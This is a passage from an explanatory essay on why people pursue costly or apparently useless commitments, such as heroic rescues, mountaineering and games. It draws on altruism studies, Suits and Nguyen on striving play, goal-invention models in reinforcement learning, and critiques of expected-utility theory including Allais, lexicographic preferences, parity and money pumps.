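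There is some evidence that such people really are modest. Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations of real-world extraordinary altruists*, compared 207 controls with 347 people who had made a rare sacrifice for others, including kidney donors, aid workers and 27 Carnegie heroes. The trait that most consistently set the altruists apart was honesty-humility, which includes an unwillingness to exploit other people. Five of the six groups, including the Carnegie heroes, scored higher on it than the controls. This supports the claim that they are unselfish, but it is also a reason to treat their own accounts with care, because humble people tend to play down a difficult decision.

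Medal winners are also an unusual group. People who weighed the danger and did not attempt a rescue get no medals, so interviews with winners can't show how often quick reactions lead people to hold back. Interviews also leave out rescuers who died, and *Psychopathy to Altruism* reports that 12 of the 94 recipients in 2016 died in their attempts. Most importantly for the commitment view, the Fund excludes anyone responsible for the victim's safety, and a Fund official quoted by Radiolab (2010) says it also excludes the military. The sample therefore leaves out people like the crews who went for Hambleton, whose sense of duty came partly from their job.

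A fast response may also be a habit. Rand and Epstein suggest that in daily life helping usually benefits the helper in the long run, because we meet the same friends and colleagues again. People therefore learn to help automatically, and sometimes do so even when it could kill them. On this account, such a rescue looks more like an error than an act of commitment.

The psychologist Howard Rachlin treats commitment as a strategy. He argues that each selfish choice, taken alone, is more attractive than the altruistic one, so people can gain from altruism only if they commit to a pattern of behaviour instead of deciding case by case. This could explain why a rescuer does not stop to think, but it means he had a self-interested reason to become that kind of person.

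Habits can also come from commitments. Darryn Frost helped to fight off a knife attacker near London Bridge in 2019. He says in *Situational awareness and situational heroism* that he saw apartheid violence and school bullying while growing up in South Africa, and taught himself to override his fear when someone else needed help. His reaction during the attack may have been automatic, but he had decided years earlier that he wanted to be able to act despite fear.

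### Warm glow, and Batson's experiments

The economist James Andreoni proposed around 1990 that people give partly because giving itself feels good. In his model, a donor's utility depends on three things:

U = U(x, G, g)

Here x is what the donor spends on himself, G is the total the charity receives, and g is his own gift. A donor who cares only about the total has no reason to mind who pays, so if the government taxes him £10 and passes it to the charity, he should cut his own gift by £10. A donor who also enjoys the warm glow of giving will cut it by less, because the tax gives him no glow. Studies often find that donors cut their gifts by less than the full amount, which fits Andreoni's model. But someone who thinks he has a duty to give might do the same, since paying a tax does not fulfil that duty.

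The psychologist Daniel Batson tried to distinguish helping for the other person's sake from helping to feel better. In an experiment published in 1981, he and his colleagues had 44 women students watch another student, Elaine, appear to receive painful electric shocks. Elaine was working with the experimenters and received none. The students could offer to take her place.

Batson's team told some students that they would have to watch only two of the ten rounds of shocks, so they could leave soon even if they refused to help. The others would have to watch all ten. The team also told some students that Elaine's values and interests were very like their own, which should have increased their empathy for her. If students helped only to stop their own distress, those who could leave early should have helped less, whatever they felt about Elaine.

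| Share who offered to take Elaine's place | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike them (low empathy) | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine like them (high empathy) | 91% | 82% |

The students with less empathy behaved as the selfish explanation predicts. Those with more empathy mostly stayed to help even when they could leave. Each group had only 11 students, and critics pointed out that students who left the room could still remember Elaine and feel guilty about her. In a later study, Batson tested the warm glow more directly. Some people expected to be able to help someone and then learned that the problem had gone away without them. This news improved the mood of those who felt empathy about as much as solving the problem themselves did, although it should have disappointed anyone who wanted the glow of helping.

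Similarly, Rhoads and colleagues found that Carnegie heroes scored lower than controls on a measure of how absorbed people become in their own distress during an emergency. People who rescue others to calm themselves down should, if anything, score higher.

This is good evidence against the claim that all helping is secretly selfish, but weaker evidence for the commitment view. Batson's empathetic students wanted Elaine's pain to stop, and people in the later study were content for someone else to stop it. Both groups cared about an outcome, even though it was someone else's, and a modeller could easily include that concern in a utility function.

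Rhoads and colleagues in fact measured altruism in roughly this way. They asked people how much money they would give up for someone at each distance in their social circle, from the closest person (N = 1) to a near-stranger (N = 100), and fitted the answers to a curve:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

V₀ is the undiscounted value of the money, v is what the person would give up, and k measures how quickly generosity falls with distance. With V₀ at £80, someone with a k of 0.05 would give up about £13 for the hundredth person, while someone with a k of 0.01 would give up £40. Kidney donors, liver donors and aid workers had lower k values than the controls, so they seem to give more weight to a stranger's welfare. The Carnegie heroes did not differ detectably from the controls, but there were too few of them to rule out a difference.

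To separate commitment from concern for outcomes, a study would have to make the two conflict. For example, researchers could ask people who had promised to help someone whether they would let an equally good helper take over, and whether they would keep the promise if breaking it would do slightly more good overall. Batson's experiments did not include a promise, and neither the Carnegie heroes nor the rescuers of Jews faced a choice that clearly separated the two motives.

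### Commitments that drive fanatics

A fanatic can also feel that he has no choice. Monroe visited a Dutch woman who had led a Hitler Youth movement during the war and still kept a shrine to Hitler in her hallway, and did not doubt her sincerity. In The Jewish Chronicle's *Ethical choices during desperate times*, Monroe writes that identity constrained the choices of rescuers, bystanders and perpetrators alike, but that they differed in how they saw other people. The Nazis saw themselves as under siege, and by dehumanising Jews they excluded them from the group to whom they thought they owed anything. This may explain how both the rescuer's devotion and the fanatic's arise, but the judgement that the first is admirable and the second monstrous needs a separate basis.

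Frankfurt accepts that people can be wholehearted in a terrible cause. He describes what it is to care about something and doesn't claim that caring makes anyone good. Williams likewise allows that a ground project may conflict with morality. He holds that a person has a reason to act only if that reason connects somehow with what he already cares about. If nothing a fanatic cares about would lead him to stop, then on Williams's view he has no reason to stop. We can still call him cruel and do everything possible to stop him.

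Sen's definition of commitment doesn't require commitments to be moral, and he recognised that they may come from religion or politics and may be badly thought out. He suggested that people can rank their own sets of preferences, and so may wish they had different ones. In *Identity and Violence* (2006), he added that people belong to many groups at once, and that those who promote violence persuade them that only one of these matters. He proposed that people reason about which loyalty should come first, but this helps only with people who are still willing to do so.

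Anderson can say more, because she requires the attitude behind an act to make sense, and she thinks people must be able to defend their attitudes to others. A Nazi's contempt for Jews fails this test, however faithfully his acts express it. The test depends on who takes part in the discussion, since the Nazis had excluded the people best placed to object.

Wolf can say that the woman with the shrine devoted herself to something that did not deserve it. But Wolf does not count only moral worth, and she does not claim that a meaningful life must be morally good. Her standard therefore gives clearer grounds for criticising someone who copies out *War and Peace* than for criticising a ruler who works thousands of labourers to death to build a magnificent temple. The temple may well be worth a lifetime's devotion, but the labourers' deaths are still a reason not to build it.

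## The view that the pursuit gives the goal its worth

Susan Wolf describes a woman who copies out *War and Peace* by hand although anyone can buy a printed copy, and Wolf thinks the copying does not deserve such devotion. Reaching a summit is just as useless, but a defender of climbing can answer that the climber mainly wants the climb, and picked a summit because a climb has to lead somewhere. On this view, a goal that is worthless in itself can still be worth pursuing if the pursuit is good. The copyist's mistake might then be that she chose a dull activity, rather than that its product is useless.

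### Choosing the end for the sake of the means

The philosopher Bernard Suits developed this idea for games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole and could most easily carry it there, but the rules make her hit it with a club from several hundred metres away.

In Suits's fuller definition, a game has a goal that someone could describe without mentioning the rules, such as the ball being in the hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, and players accept this restriction because it makes the activity possible. This last condition separates games from ordinary inconvenience. A surgeon who scrubs her hands for several minutes also accepts a slower procedure, but she does so to protect the patient.

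People usually choose means to suit their ends. In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that many players do the reverse and take up the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle to reach it. He calls this striving play and distinguishes it from achievement play, in which the player wants to win. His evidence includes party games such as Twister, in which players twist themselves into awkward positions until someone falls over. The falls are the best part, but only if the players are trying to stay up, because nobody laughs at a deliberate fall. So the players have to want to stay up during the game, even though they would be disappointed if nobody fell.

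Striving play could explain why climbers give such poor reasons for climbing. While climbing, a climber may care only about reaching the top, and a week later she may say that the top hardly mattered. Both can be true if she adopted the goal temporarily, but she also has to be able to give it up. A chess player does this when the game ends, whereas a climber with summit fever keeps going past her turnaround time. If she wanted only the struggle, she would lose very little by turning back just below the top.

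### A flight to the summit

Suppose someone offers a climber a free flight to the top of the mountain she is preparing to climb. This is possible even on Everest, where the French pilot Didier Delsalle landed a helicopter in 2005. The climber would probably refuse, and think that the person offering had misunderstood what she wanted. If she wanted only to be on the summit, she should accept, because the flight would get her there more safely and with less effort. Being on the summit can therefore lack the value that made her want to reach it if she gets there without climbing.

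Her refusal does not prove that she values the struggle, because she may want other people to admire her. If the flight were secret and everyone would believe she had climbed, someone who cared only about her reputation could accept it. Someone who wanted to prove her courage to herself would still refuse, as would someone who loved climbing. Asking whether they would repeat a hard route they had already climbed many times could help tell these two apart. Repeating it would give the first climber little new evidence of her courage, but the second might still enjoy it.

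Polar travel is a real version of the example. The philosopher Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, recalls that Roald Amundsen reached the South Pole in December 1911 with skis and dogsleds, and flew over the North Pole in an airship in 1926. Nobody now needs skis to reach either pole, yet people fly to Antarctica to "ski the last degree" of latitude to the South Pole, a distance of about 110 kilometres. Flying most of the way and skiing the rest would be odd unless the skiing was part of the attraction.

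Lederman also counts Amundsen's and Robert Falcon Scott's original expeditions as projects with unnecessary obstacles. Scott is a doubtful example. He brought motorised sledges in the hope that they would help, and his men hauled their supplies themselves after the motors failed. He had struggled greatly to reach the Pole, but he had wanted to get there first, and he was devastated to arrive a month after Amundsen, "without the reward of priority".

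### Why useless goals might help people think

Suits and Nguyen describe what players value, but not why people so readily come to want useless things. The cognitive scientists Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024) offer a possible explanation in *In praise of folly*. They argue that even foolish or unreachable goals help people think, because the goals contain structured information. For example, a child who has decided to cross the dining room without touching the floor can start thinking about chairs and cushions, and can tell whether a plan would work, while a child told to have a new idea has nowhere to start.

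Chu and colleagues add that other people can use these ideas without sharing the original goal, so odd goals can drive cultural change over generations. Alchemists never turned lead into gold, but chemists inherited some of their equipment and methods. Like signalling, these benefits may explain why people have the motive even if people aren't seeking them. The child on the chairs, for example, need not care about becoming a better thinker.

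In *Not Playing by the Rules*, two of these researchers, Chu and Schulz (2023), tested whether children at play choose to put in unnecessary effort. They brought 38 children aged four and five into two rooms. In one, some pencils stood in a cup on a low desk and others hung on the wall, the highest reachable only by jumping. In the other, a box of stickers lay at the centre of a spiral path marked on the carpet. The researchers asked each child for help with one task and suggested playing the other as a game of trying to get the object.

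In another experiment, children searched for a ball that was equally likely to be in a single drawer or somewhere in a set of twelve, or for a musical button on a toy with two buttons or one with eight. Starting with the smaller set is more efficient. In the practical version, the children needed the ball for a ramp or the button to make a puppet dance, while in the play version the experimenter called the task hide-and-seek.

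| Children who chose the costlier option | Practical request | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching pencils or stickers, ages 4–5 | 7 of 38 | 25 of 38 |
| Searching, ages 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, repeated with new children, ages 4–5 | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, age 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

The four- and five-year-olds chose the harder search much more often in play. When the experimenter asked which search was easier, most of them answered correctly, including most of those who had just chosen the harder one. The three-year-olds often chose the larger set either way, and their answers suggest that many did not realise it would take longer to search.

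After choosing the harder option, the children still acted purposefully. All 13 who chose a pencil on the wall during play reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who avoided the direct route to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round it five times, at one point putting the stickers back in the box before starting again. Chu and Schulz call this behaviour "conditionally rational", meaning efficient given a goal and constraints that the child has chosen. This description closely matches Suits's definition.

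The evidence is stronger for some tasks than for others. All 19 children asked to fetch the stickers for a practical purpose went straight to them, while 12 of the 19 who were playing took a longer or harder route. With the pencils, the figures were 7 of 19 and 13 of 19, a difference that could be due to chance. The experimenters also used the words "play" and "game", so the children may have been showing that they knew what a game is. Chu and Schulz acknowledge this, but doubt that it explains the results, because the children invented their own constraints for each task.

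More importantly, the experiments did not measure whether the children had better ideas after taking the harder route. *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism* (Chu, 2023) offers some indirect support. In another part of this doctoral research, children and adults judged ideas mainly by how well they answered a question, and so endorsed speculative and even implausible ones. A question can therefore keep people working on an idea before they have any evidence for it. But it remains to be shown that someone who adopts useless goals discovers more than someone who sticks to useful ones.

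### Modelling goals that people invent

Some AI researchers have tried to describe such goals formally. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to collect as much reward as possible, and researchers often give the reward for reaching a particular state. Davidson and Gureckis (2024), in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning*, question whether reducing every goal to a reward function is adequate for people who specify goals for machines or for agents that set their own.

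Davidson, Todd and colleagues propose a richer representation of goals in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). One unusual goal they cite is Gareth Wild's attempt to park in every space in a grocery store's car park. To collect other goals, they showed people a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a single-player game with a scoring system. They then translated 98 of these games by hand into short computer programs.

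Each program scores a record of everything the player did. In one game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A player who walked over and put the block down would leave the room in the same state but score nothing. A program can score the climb and the flight differently because the score depends on how the player reached the end state.

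Davidson and colleagues also built a system that invents games. It learned to distinguish the human games from corrupted versions, then repeatedly altered and recombined game programs, keeping the best of each type. A separate group of 100 people rated a selection of human and generated games. They gave similar ratings to the human games and to generated games of the same types, but found generated games of new types less fun to play and less like something a person would invent.

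This describes what an invented goal contains, but doesn't explain why anyone would adopt it. The system searches for games that resemble human ones, without a further aim such as satisfying curiosity or improving a skill. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that it is unclear how to write a program for an abstract goal such as doing well in school. They also left out games whose descriptions were too unclear or subjective. A climber's wish to climb a mountain "properly" might be similarly hard to write as a program.

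In December 2025, the cognitive scientist Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposed a way for an agent to choose its own goals. The agent picks a goal and gets a reward for reaching it. It chooses the goal by how much better it expects to do than its current estimate:

U = V − V̂

V is the reward the agent will actually collect by pursuing the goal, with delayed rewards counting for less. V̂ is the agent's own estimate of V, and U is the pull of the goal. U equals the total of the surprises the agent can expect on the way, with later ones counting for less, since each surprise corrects part of the original estimate. With some made-up numbers, it works like this:

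| Goal | Actual value V | Estimate V̂ | Pull U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar hill | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A new peak | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| An impossible wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gershman's agent chooses the new peak, whereas an agent that only maximised its reward would climb the familiar hill every day. Once Gershman's agent has learned to climb the new peak, V̂ rises to 0.6 and the peak no longer attracts the agent. This resembles a climber who comes home and starts planning another expedition. To account for people who enjoy repeating a favourite route, Gershman suggests a version that gives some weight to V itself as well as to the surprise.

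In its simple form, the model does not distinguish climbing a mountain from flying to the top. The agent gets the same reward however it reaches the goal, so a helicopter is an efficient route. If the agent already knows about the helicopter, reaching the summit would not surprise it, so it chooses a different goal. Yet people kept climbing Everest after Delsalle landed a helicopter there. Gershman allows for more complicated rewards, so an agent could perhaps choose between programs like those of Davidson and colleagues, which record how a player succeeds.

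The two explanations of odd goals also differ on impossible ones. Chu and colleagues think an unreachable goal can be worth having for the ideas it produces, but Gershman's agent has no reason to choose a goal it knows it cannot reach. The agent must also somehow predict which goals it is underestimating. Gershman says the proposal is not yet a fully worked-out algorithm, and that experiments still have to test whether it predicts the goals people choose.

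### Rescuers want the victim safe

The view that the pursuit is what matters fits mountaineering well, but it fails for most rescues. If someone had offered the crews who went after Hambleton a guaranteed way to get him out without flying, they would surely have taken it. A rescuer who turned down an easier method because he wanted a more demanding rescue would be putting his own enjoyment ahead of another man's life.

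Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, came closer to testing this with an online version of the laboratory task in which people stuck with a chosen goal after learning that it required more work. The goals involved helping characters in short stories, such as lost or hungry kittens. In one version, 41 adults chose whom to help in four stories, and in two of these they then learned that the problem had already gone away or that someone else had solved it. On average, they stuck with the harder task in 1.41 of the two stories where the problem remained, but only 0.85 of the two where it was gone.

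Participants cared less about a helping task once nobody needed the help. They still chose it surprisingly often, given that it was more work and the imaginary kittens were safe. Chu and Schulz suggest that a goal becomes rewarding as soon as people adopt it, because it helps them decide what to do next. In *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, Holton, Niv and O'Reilly propose that sticking to a goal saves mental effort, prevents distraction and keeps people motivated when rewards are scarce. Either could explain why someone carries on with an unnecessary task, but a few clicks to help imaginary kittens are poor evidence about people who risk their lives.

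The same project can also attract people for different reasons. A mountain rescue volunteer may love the skill and look forward to training, while hoping that nobody ever needs saving. Kennedy said that Americans chose to go to the Moon because it was hard, which resembles Suits's view, but privately he wanted to beat the Soviet Union. Donors to the Sagrada Família might have welcomed the church being completed overnight without their money, but any who gave to atone for their sins would have had nothing left to give towards.

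Research is similarly mixed. A mathematician may avoid reading the solution to a problem she is enjoying, as someone doing a crossword avoids the answers. A scientist looking for a cure would usually be glad if someone else found it. Many researchers want both the answer and the satisfaction of finding it, and they don't have to choose between the two as long as no one else can give them the answer.

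### When a machine finishes the task

Lederman imagines a future in which AI makes the discoveries and does all the necessary work. He dreads this future even if it goes well, though he does not think it would be worse overall. He argues that we would not think less of Alexander Fleming's life if it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years earlier, because Fleming still saved all those people. He concludes that a discovery matters for what it brings about, and that being first does not matter in itself. He thinks it would be narcissistic to regret the end of other people's suffering because it takes away one's own chance to be a hero.

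He grieves all the same, because he was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it". He compares this to the loss of local dialects in the Italian valley where his wife's parents live. Behind their village, every hundred yards of the path to the summer pastures has its own name. Young people now drive up, too fast to name the places they pass. They still reach the pastures and would not want the old poverty back, but he thinks it is reasonable to grieve for what has been lost.

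Lederman finds some hope in sport and games. Chess is more popular than ever, decades after a computer beat the world champion, and aeroplanes did not stop people competing in the high jump. One reader, Jason Polak, objected that spectators want to see a human jump, whereas people want the finished product from intellectual work. Lederman replied that people might come to value the human activity there too.

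In *The Grasshopper*, Suits had already imagined a utopia where machines meet every need and people have nothing left to do but play games. People who enjoy science can work on problems that computers have solved, as long as they don't look up the answers. But the book ends with a darker vision, in which the inhabitants decide that lives spent on games are hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones and that solved scientific problems need solving again. Scott would have understood them, because an obstacle he had chosen for himself would not have given him what he wanted.

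AI assistants can cause a smaller version of the same loss. Suppose a mathematician has spent three years on a theorem and asks an assistant to check one step, and it sends back a complete, correct proof. This saves her a great deal of time if she needed the theorem for other work, but if she wanted to work out the proof herself, it takes away her chance to do so. A climber who accepts a flight can still climb the mountain later, but the mathematician cannot forget the proof. If the assistant publishes it, nobody else can be the first to find it either.

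Holding back the answer can do far more harm. A chemist may enjoy searching for a drug, but patients need it as soon as possible, so her enjoyment would be a poor reason to make them wait. Nobody is waiting for the answer to a crossword, and the person who asked for help may have wanted only a hint.

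## Whether a utility function leaves anything out

A mathematician who wants a proof only if she finds it herself can still have a utility function. A modeller gives a high number to "she proved it" and a low number to "the assistant proved it", and she maximises utility by turning down the assistant's help. The same method seems to work for a climber who refuses a flight to the summit, or a crew who will not leave a man behind. It is less obvious that it works for every project that people cannot easily justify, or that we can still learn anything from a model flexible enough to fit them all.

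### What the theorem proves

Much of the case for utility functions rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences among gambles, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the four conditions, or axioms, that the theorem requires.

Completeness means that, for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C. Continuity means that if she ranks one outcome between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Independence means that if two gambles offer the same chance of the same prize, that shared part should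 not affect which gamble she prefers.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all four axioms, it is possible to assign numbers to outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If her preferences break any of the axioms, no such numbers exist.

The numbers in a utility function come from a person's preferences. Suppose a climber would be equally content to turn back or to go on with a 99% chance of reaching the summit and a 1% chance of dying. If we set death at 0 and the summit at 100, turning back must be 99. We could pick a different zero and unit, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, so we cannot tell from the numbers whether she wants the summit more than another climber does.

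The theorem therefore doesn't imply that she calculates anything, or that a utility of 99 causes her to turn back. It also doesn't determine what she should want, since someone who cared only about owning as many teaspoons as possible could satisfy all four axioms.

### Writing the rule into the outcome

The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome. Utilitarians have tended to include only what an act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually include everything that would be true if someone performed the act. The outcome of breaking a promise then includes the broken promise itself. Consequentialising a moral rule means counting whatever the rule holds against an act as a mark against the act's outcome instead. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that any plausible moral theory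 can be consequentialised.

The rule "leave no one behind" is easy to treat this way. In the head count for the flight of 6 April, flying changed the expected number of survivors by 2p − 6q, where p is the chance of rescue and q is the chance of losing the helicopter. If p is 20% and q is 15%, flying lowers the expected number of survivors by 0.5, so a leader who counts only survivors stays at base. Now suppose his squadron has a rule against abandoning anyone. The modeller adds "we left them there" to every outcome of staying and makes it as bad as losing one life. Staying now scores −1 and flying −0.5, so the leader flies.

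It may also matter under the rule who abandons the man. Suppose that by leaving its own man, this squadron could free enough aircraft for two other squadrons to reach theirs. If every abandonment is equally bad, the squadron should leave him, since one abandonment is better than two. Someone who sees the rule as a duty would probably refuse. The modeller can allow for this by ranking "we abandoned our man" as worse than "they abandoned both of theirs".

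In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) objects that if each person ranks outcomes from their own position, there is no longer one good that everyone ought to maximise. This is a problem for a moral theory based on a single good, but not for a utility function, which represents only one person's preferences.

### When any behaviour fits

Being free to rewrite outcomes has a drawback, which shows up in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais described in the early 1950s. In this version, the prize depends on which of 100 numbered tickets is drawn.

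| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Second | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Third | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Fourth | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer the second gamble to the first, but the third to the fourth. Tickets 35–100 pay the same in the first gamble as in the second, and the same in the third as in the fourth, so under independence they should not affect either choice. Without those tickets, the first gamble is identical to the third and the second to the fourth. Preferring the second to the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0), and preferring the third to the fourth requires the reverse, so no utilities for the three amounts can produce both preferences.

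But winning nothing may feel worse to someone who could have had $2,400 for certain. If the modeller lists "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" as a separate outcome with a lower utility, both choices maximise expected utility.

That may well be how people see the gambles, but the theory sets no limit on such rewriting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. We could infer that he gets more utility from an apple than from an orange. Or we could give a utility of 1 to buying exactly ten apples and then two oranges, and 0 to everything else. The second function fits his purchases perfectly, but it doesn't help us predict what he will buy tomorrow. We could write one like it for any other purchases, or even for an agent that does nothing.

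According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory can reply in two ways. They can limit how outcomes are described, either by balancing fit against simplicity across everything known about a person's preferences, or by distinguishing between outcomes only if someone could reasonably care about the difference. Or they can agree that no behaviour could refute the theory, and use it to organise what we know about someone's beliefs and desires.

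Limiting the descriptions is more useful for costly projects. The modeller in the rescue example could have chosen any penalty for leaving a man behind, but suppose he has to use the same one for every mission. If the squadron flies when it expects to lose half a life on balance, and refuses when it expects to lose 1.6, the penalty must lie between 0.5 and 1.6 lives. The model then predicts that the squadron will refuse a mission with an expected net loss of two lives. If the squadron flies anyway, the modeller has learned that a single fixed penalty doesn't explain its choices.

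### Absolute priorities

A large enough expected loss would have outweighed the squadron's rule. Some people say that nothing could outweigh theirs. Suppose a colonel will never accept any risk of abandoning a man to save aircraft, but prefers to save aircraft when nobody's rescue depends on it. Economists call this a lexicographic preference, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

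The colonel's best outcome is that he abandons nobody and keeps his aircraft. Next comes abandoning nobody and losing the aircraft, and worst is abandoning a man and keeping them. Let the best outcome be worth 1, the middle one 0 and the worst −999,999. A plan that risks the worst outcome with probability p, and otherwise gives the best, has an expected utility of:

(1 − p) − 999,999p = 1 − 1,000,000p

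This is more than 0 whenever p is below one in a million. A colonel with these utilities would therefore accept a one in two million chance of abandoning a man rather than lose the aircraft for certain, but the real colonel would not. A larger penalty for abandoning a man only lowers the risk below which the model mispredicts his choice. His preferences break the continuity axiom, because no gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good to him as the middle outcome.

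A single number cannot always represent absolute priorities, even when no gambling is involved. Suppose the men's safety and the money left over can each vary smoothly, and the colonel always puts safety first. At each level of safety, having £1 left must get a higher number than having nothing left, so there is a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap, because any increase in safety outranks any amount of money. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. Mathematicians can put all the fractions in a numbered list, but no such list can include every level of safety, so there are too many levels for each to have its own gap. A modeller can still describe the colonel with two numbers, one for safety and one for money, and compare money only when safety is equal.

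Probably few people have such preferences. Most would say that no chance of dying, however small, is worth taking for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, at a tiny risk of being hit by a car. The commanders in Saigon also stopped sending helicopters for Hambleton while he was still alive and in radio contact.

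The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how people react when someone puts a price on something they hold sacred. He and his colleagues asked participants to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a boy's life and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants condemned him if he chose the other needs. They also thought worse of him if he saved the boy after long thought than if he did so immediately. When he had to choose which of two sick boys to save, they thought better of him for taking his time.

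Participants evidently objected to the weighing as well as to the result. A function that scores only whether the boy lives would score both administrators the same, so the modeller would have to count the hesitation as part of the outcome. But Tetlock also found that some people who opposed a market in human organs became less opposed when told that it was the only way to save certain lives and would include safeguards for the poor. Their refusal therefore depended on how they saw the trade. People who refuse to trade a life for money may accept trading some lives for others, which is how NICE describes its own decisions.

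### Choices that depend on the menu

A person's preference between two options can also seem to change when a third is added. Sen gave the example of a guest who is offered a bowl of fruit. She politely takes nothing if the bowl holds one apple, but takes an apple if it holds two. She seems to prefer taking nothing to taking an apple in the first case but the reverse in the second, so no fixed utilities for "an apple" and "nothing" can explain both choices.

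Brown describes a moral theory with the same feature. It permits any option that produces at least 80% as much well-being as the best one available. If the best option, A, produces 100 units of well-being and option B produces 80, the theory permits both.

| | Third option produces 120 | Third option produces 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total permitted | 96 | 80 |
| Option A (100) | Permitted | Permitted |
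| Option B (80) | Forbidden | Permitted |

If we have to infer a ranking from what the theory permits, A is better than B in the first case and equal to it in the second, although neither has changed. The theory fits anyone who thinks a rescue only needs to be good enough. Whether such a person judged a plan acceptable would depend on what else the squadron could have tried.

The philosopher John Broome would say that the guest's two apples are different options. If the menu affects how she sees an option, the option's description should include the menu. She has then ranked "one of two apples" above "nothing" and "nothing" above "the last apple". This seems right about the guest, whose manners give her an obvious reason to distinguish the two apples. Brown's objection is that once the value of every option depends on the menu, many different rankings fit the same verdicts. If taking nothing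 from a bowl of one apple also counts as a different option from taking nothing from a bowl of two, the guest never chooses between options from different bowls, so her choices cannot show how she ranks the last apple against one of two.

### Options on a par

Completeness requires people to rank everything, but sometimes they can't. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, considers someone comparing a career in accounting with one in skydiving. Chang thinks two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good, and calls this fourth possibility parity. Philosophers have usually assumed that if two options are comparable, one must be better or they must be equally good.

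Her small-improvement argument shows why parity differs from equality. Suppose someone has thought carefully about careers in accounting and skydiving and judges neither to be better. The accounting firm then raises its offer by £500 a year. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would make accounting better. But the person may reasonably find the choice just as hard as before. In that case, the better-paid accounting job is better than the original one but not better than skydiving, so the original careers were not equal. A climber choosing between an expedition and a summer with her children might likewise find the choice no easier if the expedition became slightly cheaper.

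She might instead not know which career is better, or "better" might be too vague to settle the case. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang explains that she argues for parity by ruling out such alternatives. She accepts that the small-improvement argument doesn't rule out vagueness by itself, so she argues against it separately. The chaining argument is meant to show that the options are comparable. A miserable career in skydiving is plainly worse than a good one in accounting. If we improve the skydiving career in tiny steps, it seems odd that one step could make the two careers impossible to compare. A critic can reply that removing grains one at a time from a heap of sand eventually leaves no heap, although no single removal seems to make the difference.

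Whichever account is right, an observer who sees only behaviour will miss the difficulty. The person has to take one job or the other, and if her preferences are defined as what she chooses, they must be complete. The observer could test whether she was indifferent by offering her a small payment to switch. Someone who was indifferent should accept it, but someone whose options are on a par may not.

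Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people did show incomplete preferences, and suggest representing them with ranges instead of single numbers. Accounting might be given a range of 60 to 80 and skydiving 55 to 85, with one option preferred only when its whole range lies above the other's. If accounting improves slightly and both ends of its range rise by 1, the ranges still overlap, so neither option is preferred. These ranges are still numerical, but they are not a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense.

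### Whether breaking the axioms costs anything

Defenders of the axioms can say that these cases only show people being irrational. Their main argument is the money pump. Suppose a climber with a permit for peak A prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She swaps A for B, then B for C. Because she prefers A to C, she should be willing to pay a little, say £10, to swap C for A. She then has her original permit and £10 less, and someone could offer her the same trades again.

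The colonel's preferences don't form a cycle, so this simple money pump doesn't work on him. Incomplete preferences are more vulnerable to exploitation. Suppose the job-seeker has the accounting offer with the extra £500. She regards skydiving as neither better nor worse than accounting, with or without the extra £500, so she might swap the higher offer for skydiving and then swap skydiving for the original accounting offer. She would end up with the same job for £500 less, although neither swap went against her preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson used this kind of argument in 2022 to defend completeness, and then relied on completeness to defend the other axioms.

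Some AI safety researchers have argued that any sufficiently capable AI would avoid such losses and would therefore behave as if it maximised expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that an agent who cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available to it. The proof by von Neumann and Morgenstern, for example, assumes completeness and does not show what happens to agents whose preferences are incomplete.

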